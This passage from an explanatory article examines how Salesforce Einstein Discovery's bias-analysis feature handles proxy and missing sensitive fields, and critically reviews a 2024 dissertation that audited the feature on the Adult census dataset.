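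DataRobot offers this separation as a setting. Users can choose a protected field for the software to use in reducing bias, and leave a box unticked to keep that field out of the model's inputs. The company recommends this for customers who are not allowed to use sensitive data as an input, or prefer not to. Salesforce could answer much of Maguire's objection with a similar option for its bias analysis.

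### When nobody collected the sensitive field

Often the table has no race column to mark, because the bank may never have asked about race or may not have been allowed to. Einstein Discovery then cannot compare postal code with race, so it cannot report postal code as a proxy. The user can still mark postal code itself, as in the invoice example, to see which postal codes have unequal outcomes and which fields are correlated with postal code. Finding out whether those differences follow race requires information from outside the table.

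The simplest outside information is general knowledge, which is enough for a ZIP code warning like the one in Model Builder or the preset flags in the patent. Such warnings take little effort and catch well-known proxies. However, they don't measure how closely a field is linked to a sensitive one among this bank's customers, and they will miss a proxy specific to one company, like the game shop's "nameChanged".

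A company can also estimate the missing field, for example by guessing gender from first names or by attaching census figures to postal codes. Errors in these estimates usually make a proxy look weaker than it is. If the bank guessed the group of each person in the two postal areas and got 10% wrong at random, the 80/20 split would appear as 74/26, and V would drop from 0.6 to 0.48. Real errors are unlikely to be random. The software will repeatedly misclassify the same kinds of people, such as those whose names are common in several ethnic groups, so a low score from guessed data is not good evidence that a field is safe.

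Guessing also weakens the privacy argument for not collecting the data. A bank that infers customers' ethnicity from their surnames still creates a sensitive record about each of them, without their knowledge and less accurately than if it had asked.

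## What an independent audit found

Gonçalves used census records that included each person's sex and race, so her July 2024 dissertation could test whether the bias analysis reports a disparity already visible in the data. She worked independently of Salesforce. The consultancy Deloitte gave her access to the software, and two of her three supervisors came from Deloitte.

The records come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), an extract from the 1994 American census with 14 fields besides income. She trained models with "Analyze for bias" ticked on all 14 fields, then with it ticked on none, and finally in automated mode. With the first two settings, she tried each of Einstein Discovery's four algorithms. The default is a generalised linear model (GLM), and the other three, GBM, XGBoost and random forest, each combine many decision trees.

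### Results with and without marking

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, makes all these models look better than they are. Since 24,719 of the 32,560 people earned $50,000 or less, software that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 75.9% of the time. Gonçalves therefore also compared F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted high earners who really were high earners, with recall, the share of actual high earners the model found:

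F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The default model had a precision of 64.0% and a recall of 39.9%, meaning it missed about three in five high earners. Its F1 score was 49.2%.

| Algorithm | Accuracy, all marked | Accuracy, none marked | F1, all marked | F1, none marked | Bias alerts when marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM (default) | 80.1% | 80.1% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 4 |
| GBM | 80.2% | 80.2% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 4 |
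| XGBoost | 80.4% | 80.4% | 50.4% | 48.8% | 0 |
| Random forest | 79.5% | 79.3% | 46.1% | 41.1% | 4 |

Three algorithms raised the same four alerts, for age, years of education, weekly hours and "final weight", a census field that estimates how many people each record stands for. XGBoost raised none. No algorithm raised an alert for sex, race or native country, although Salesforce names sex, race and national origin as protected classes in its own training materials.

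Marking the fields made no difference to the default model, which made the same 3,130 correct and 1,759 incorrect predictions of a high income either way. Each model gives a person a score and predicts a high income if the score is above a cut-off. The F1 scores of XGBoost and random forest did change, probably because their cut-offs moved rather than because the models had learned anything different. XGBoost's cut-off was 0.486 with the fields marked and 0.504 without, while the measures of how well it ranked people stayed the same.

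When no fields were marked as sensitive, the software raised no bias alerts. It reported "No Major Issues Detected" for the default model, which was identical to the one that had triggered four alerts. The bank's loan officer would see the same message whether the model had passed the bias analysis or nobody had run the analysis. The software instead suggested new ways of grouping the values of three fields. Accepting these suggestions usually made the models slightly worse.

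Automated mode also marked no fields. It used the default algorithm, reached the same 80.1% accuracy and left out only capital gains and capital losses, so it evidently kept sex and race as candidates without checking either for bias. When Gonçalves marked the fields automated mode had chosen and retrained the model, the four alerts came back.

### The cost of excluding a flagged field

Gonçalves was reluctant to exclude any of the four flagged fields, because the software also listed them as the most important to the predictions. In the automated model she tried excluding only age, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and F1 by 10.9. The model had been only about four points more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, so it lost roughly a third of that advantage.

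Age mattered so much because the model's coefficient was −1.2116 for people aged 17 to 22 and 0.5274 for those aged 51 to 58, a difference of 1.739. If the default model is logistic, as is usual for yes/no outcomes, the predicted odds of a high income were about 5.7 (e^1.739) times as high for someone in the older group as for an otherwise identical person in the younger group.

An earlier test seems to contradict this. Excluding age and regrouping weekly hours in her first model raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.8% and F1 from 26.1% to 44.7%. But she made both changes at once, and the fields the model relied on also changed. Age and weekly hours accounted for all the importance in the first version, while years of education accounted for 71% in the second. The improvement probably came from using education rather than from dropping age.

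Gonçalves also looked for an alternative to excluding a field or ignoring the alert, the only two options the software offered. In the years-of-education field, only the top group, 13 to 16 years, passed the 80% test. She halved the number of groups, then tried groups of equal width, then groups that followed the stages of American schooling. The alert remained each time, and the default model's accuracy slipped to 79.5%. Even if regrouping had cleared the alert, it might not have made the model fairer, because merging a group that does badly with one that does well can lift the combined ratio above 80% without changing anyone's prediction.

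Two of the alerts concerned working hours and education, which most people would want an income model to use because people who work longer hours and have more education tend to earn more. Gonçalves concluded that the alerts were "mere observations that some groups were favoured over others" and not findings about fairness. She is right about final weight, which isn't a characteristic of a person. But the tool analysed every field because she had asked it to. A user who had marked only age, sex, race and native country would have had one alert, for age.

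### The missing alert for sex

That user would have had good reason to expect more. In the full census file, 6,662 of 21,790 men (30.6%) and 1,179 of 10,771 women (10.9%) earned more than $50,000. The total of 7,841 high earners matches Gonçalves's results. The disparate impact ratio for women is about 36%, less than half the 80% threshold. The data should also have failed on race, since about 12% of Black people in the file earned that much, compared with 26% of white people.

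If the software had compared recorded incomes, it would have raised both alerts. The random forest model's graph for years of education is direct evidence that the software compares predictions instead. The graph showed a selection rate of 0% for every group from 1 to 11, even though those groups include people whose education ended with high school, about 16% of whom earned more than $50,000.

Predictions alone do not explain the missing alert either, because the XGBoost model almost certainly failed the four-fifths test for sex. Gonçalves could inspect only 100 randomly chosen predictions, and the model did not predict a high income for any woman in that sample. Women make up a third of the census file, so the sample probably included about 33. If the model had been predicting high incomes for women at four-fifths of the rate for men, the chance of finding none among 33 women would be only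 about 1%.

The best explanation may be that the software reports only on fields that have weight in the model. The importance figures support this inference. In the default model they were 59.4% for age, 26.67% for years of education, 8.54% for final weight and 5.39% for weekly hours. These add up to exactly 100%, as do the four figures for GBM. Unless the display shows a short list of fields and rescales their figures, sex and race had no weight in either model, and the fields with weight were the same ones that raised alerts.

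If so, the check can miss bias that comes through related fields, which is the bias a bank most needs it to catch. A model that gives no weight to sex can still predict lower incomes for women because they work fewer paid hours on average. Likewise, a bank whose loan model relied on postal code could mark race as sensitive, get no alert and conclude that the model treats racial groups alike.

This explanation does not fit XGBoost, which relied on the same four fields. After Gonçalves switched to XGBoost, the software labelled the earlier alerts "Resolved", which she took to mean that XGBoost treats groups more equally. That is hard to believe, because to pass the test for age, the model would have had to predict high incomes for people aged 17 to 22 at no less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured age group, and fewer than one in 200 people aged 17 to 22 had a high income. Education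 should have failed too, because men without a bachelor's degree in her own sample got a low-income prediction. Perhaps the software does not run the full check on XGBoost models, or shows "Resolved" whenever an old alert does not reappear, but only Salesforce could say which.

This matters because the software's "Model Tournament" option can lead users to XGBoost. It trains all four algorithms and keeps the most accurate, which in her tests was XGBoost. Its lead was tiny and may not reflect a real difference. The software also measured how often each model scored a random high earner above a random low earner, using records held back from training. The default model averaged 81.6% and XGBoost 81.3%. A user who chose the tournament would have lost four alerts for no dependable improvement.

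Other suppliers document what their bias detection measures. For example, *Detecting bias in machine learning models*, a help page for Qlik's competing analytics product, explains that for yes/no outcomes the software compares the predicted outcomes of each group. A similar explanation from Salesforce would resolve most of the uncertainty about what Einstein measures.

### Proxies and outside models

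Gonçalves reported no proxy findings, although she described the proxy check when she introduced the feature and had marked every field. The check should have found plenty of links between fields in this data. The relationship field has the values "husband" and "wife", which together cover about 45% of the records and almost always reveal the person's sex. The years of education field is the education field expressed as numbers. Either the software displayed these links and she did not record them, or it displayed nothing, so her dissertation does not establish whether the proxy check works.

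She also trained a random forest and an XGBoost model outside Salesforce with free software. They reached accuracies of 86.4% and 86.8%, with F1 scores of almost 70%. She suggested that Einstein Discovery might be giving up accuracy to reduce bias, but her results make that unlikely, since its models scored no better when no fields were marked as sensitive. She also blamed the lower accuracy on settings that users cannot change, which is more plausible. Einstein Discovery may also have lost accuracy by ignoring useful fields. Capital gains was among the most important fields in both outside models but never among the important ones in Salesforce.

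She then tested the outside models for fairness with the Fairlearn toolkit, and both got the worst possible scores. These scores are nearly uninformative because she grouped people by age, race, sex and native country all at once. Hugging Face's copy of the dataset has ages from 17 to 90, five values for race and two for sex, and her own list of countries has 41 entries, which makes 74 × 5 × 2 × 41 = 30,340 possible groups. Kohavi and Becker, who donated the data, counted 30,162 complete records in this part of the file, and she held back a fifth of them, about 6,000 people, for testing. Many groups would therefore contain one person and have a selection rate of either 0% or 100%. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is then zero, even for a model that predicts every income correctly. Testing sex alone would have been far more informative.

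Einstein Discovery also lets customers upload models they have built elsewhere. Gonçalves uploaded a random forest after several failed attempts, but could then only copy, delete or deploy it. She could not run it or analyse it for bias before deploying it. A bank that built its loan model outside Salesforce would have to do its own bias checks before uploading it.

### How far the results reach

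These findings come from one dataset and the software as it was in 2024. The dataset records people's incomes in the 1990s, not decisions anyone made about them. Gonçalves thought the platform might do better with a company's own Salesforce records, where it would have information about how the fields relate to one another. That might improve the predictions, but it seems unlikely to help the software calculate the ratio between two selection rates.

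The design of her tests left some questions open. She told the software to minimise high incomes, rather than maximise them, only in a tournament, which XGBoost won again. The software raised no alerts with either goal, so the test could not show whether reversing the goal changes which groups are flagged.

Her reading of the results for sex is the weakest part of the dissertation. She acknowledged that sex affected the predictions, but attributed this to the actual incomes in the training data rather than to bias. But learning from unequal records is one of the main ways a model becomes biased, and the one Salesforce warns about in the training unit. She also treated the absence of alerts for sex and race as evidence that their selection rates were acceptable, which assumes the feature she was auditing works.

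Her overall verdict was harsher than that reading suggests. She wrote that the feature sometimes "came across as an afterthought", a small addition to keep up with the public conversation about AI ethics. She pointed out that it amounts to a checkbox in the manual set-up and that the software cannot tell a sensitive field from any other. She found no other features for dealing with bias, though she overlooked the model card. Her tests cannot show how much thought Salesforce put into the feature, but they support the complaint that users can easily miss it.

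Salesforce does not appear to have replied publicly, and no later outside test seems to have repeated the work. The company still documented Einstein Discovery in its August 2025 developer guide and may have changed the checks since her tests. Anyone with a licence could find out fairly quickly using the free census file. The main test is to mark sex as a sensitive field, train the default model and XGBoost, and compare any alerts with each model's predictions for men and women.
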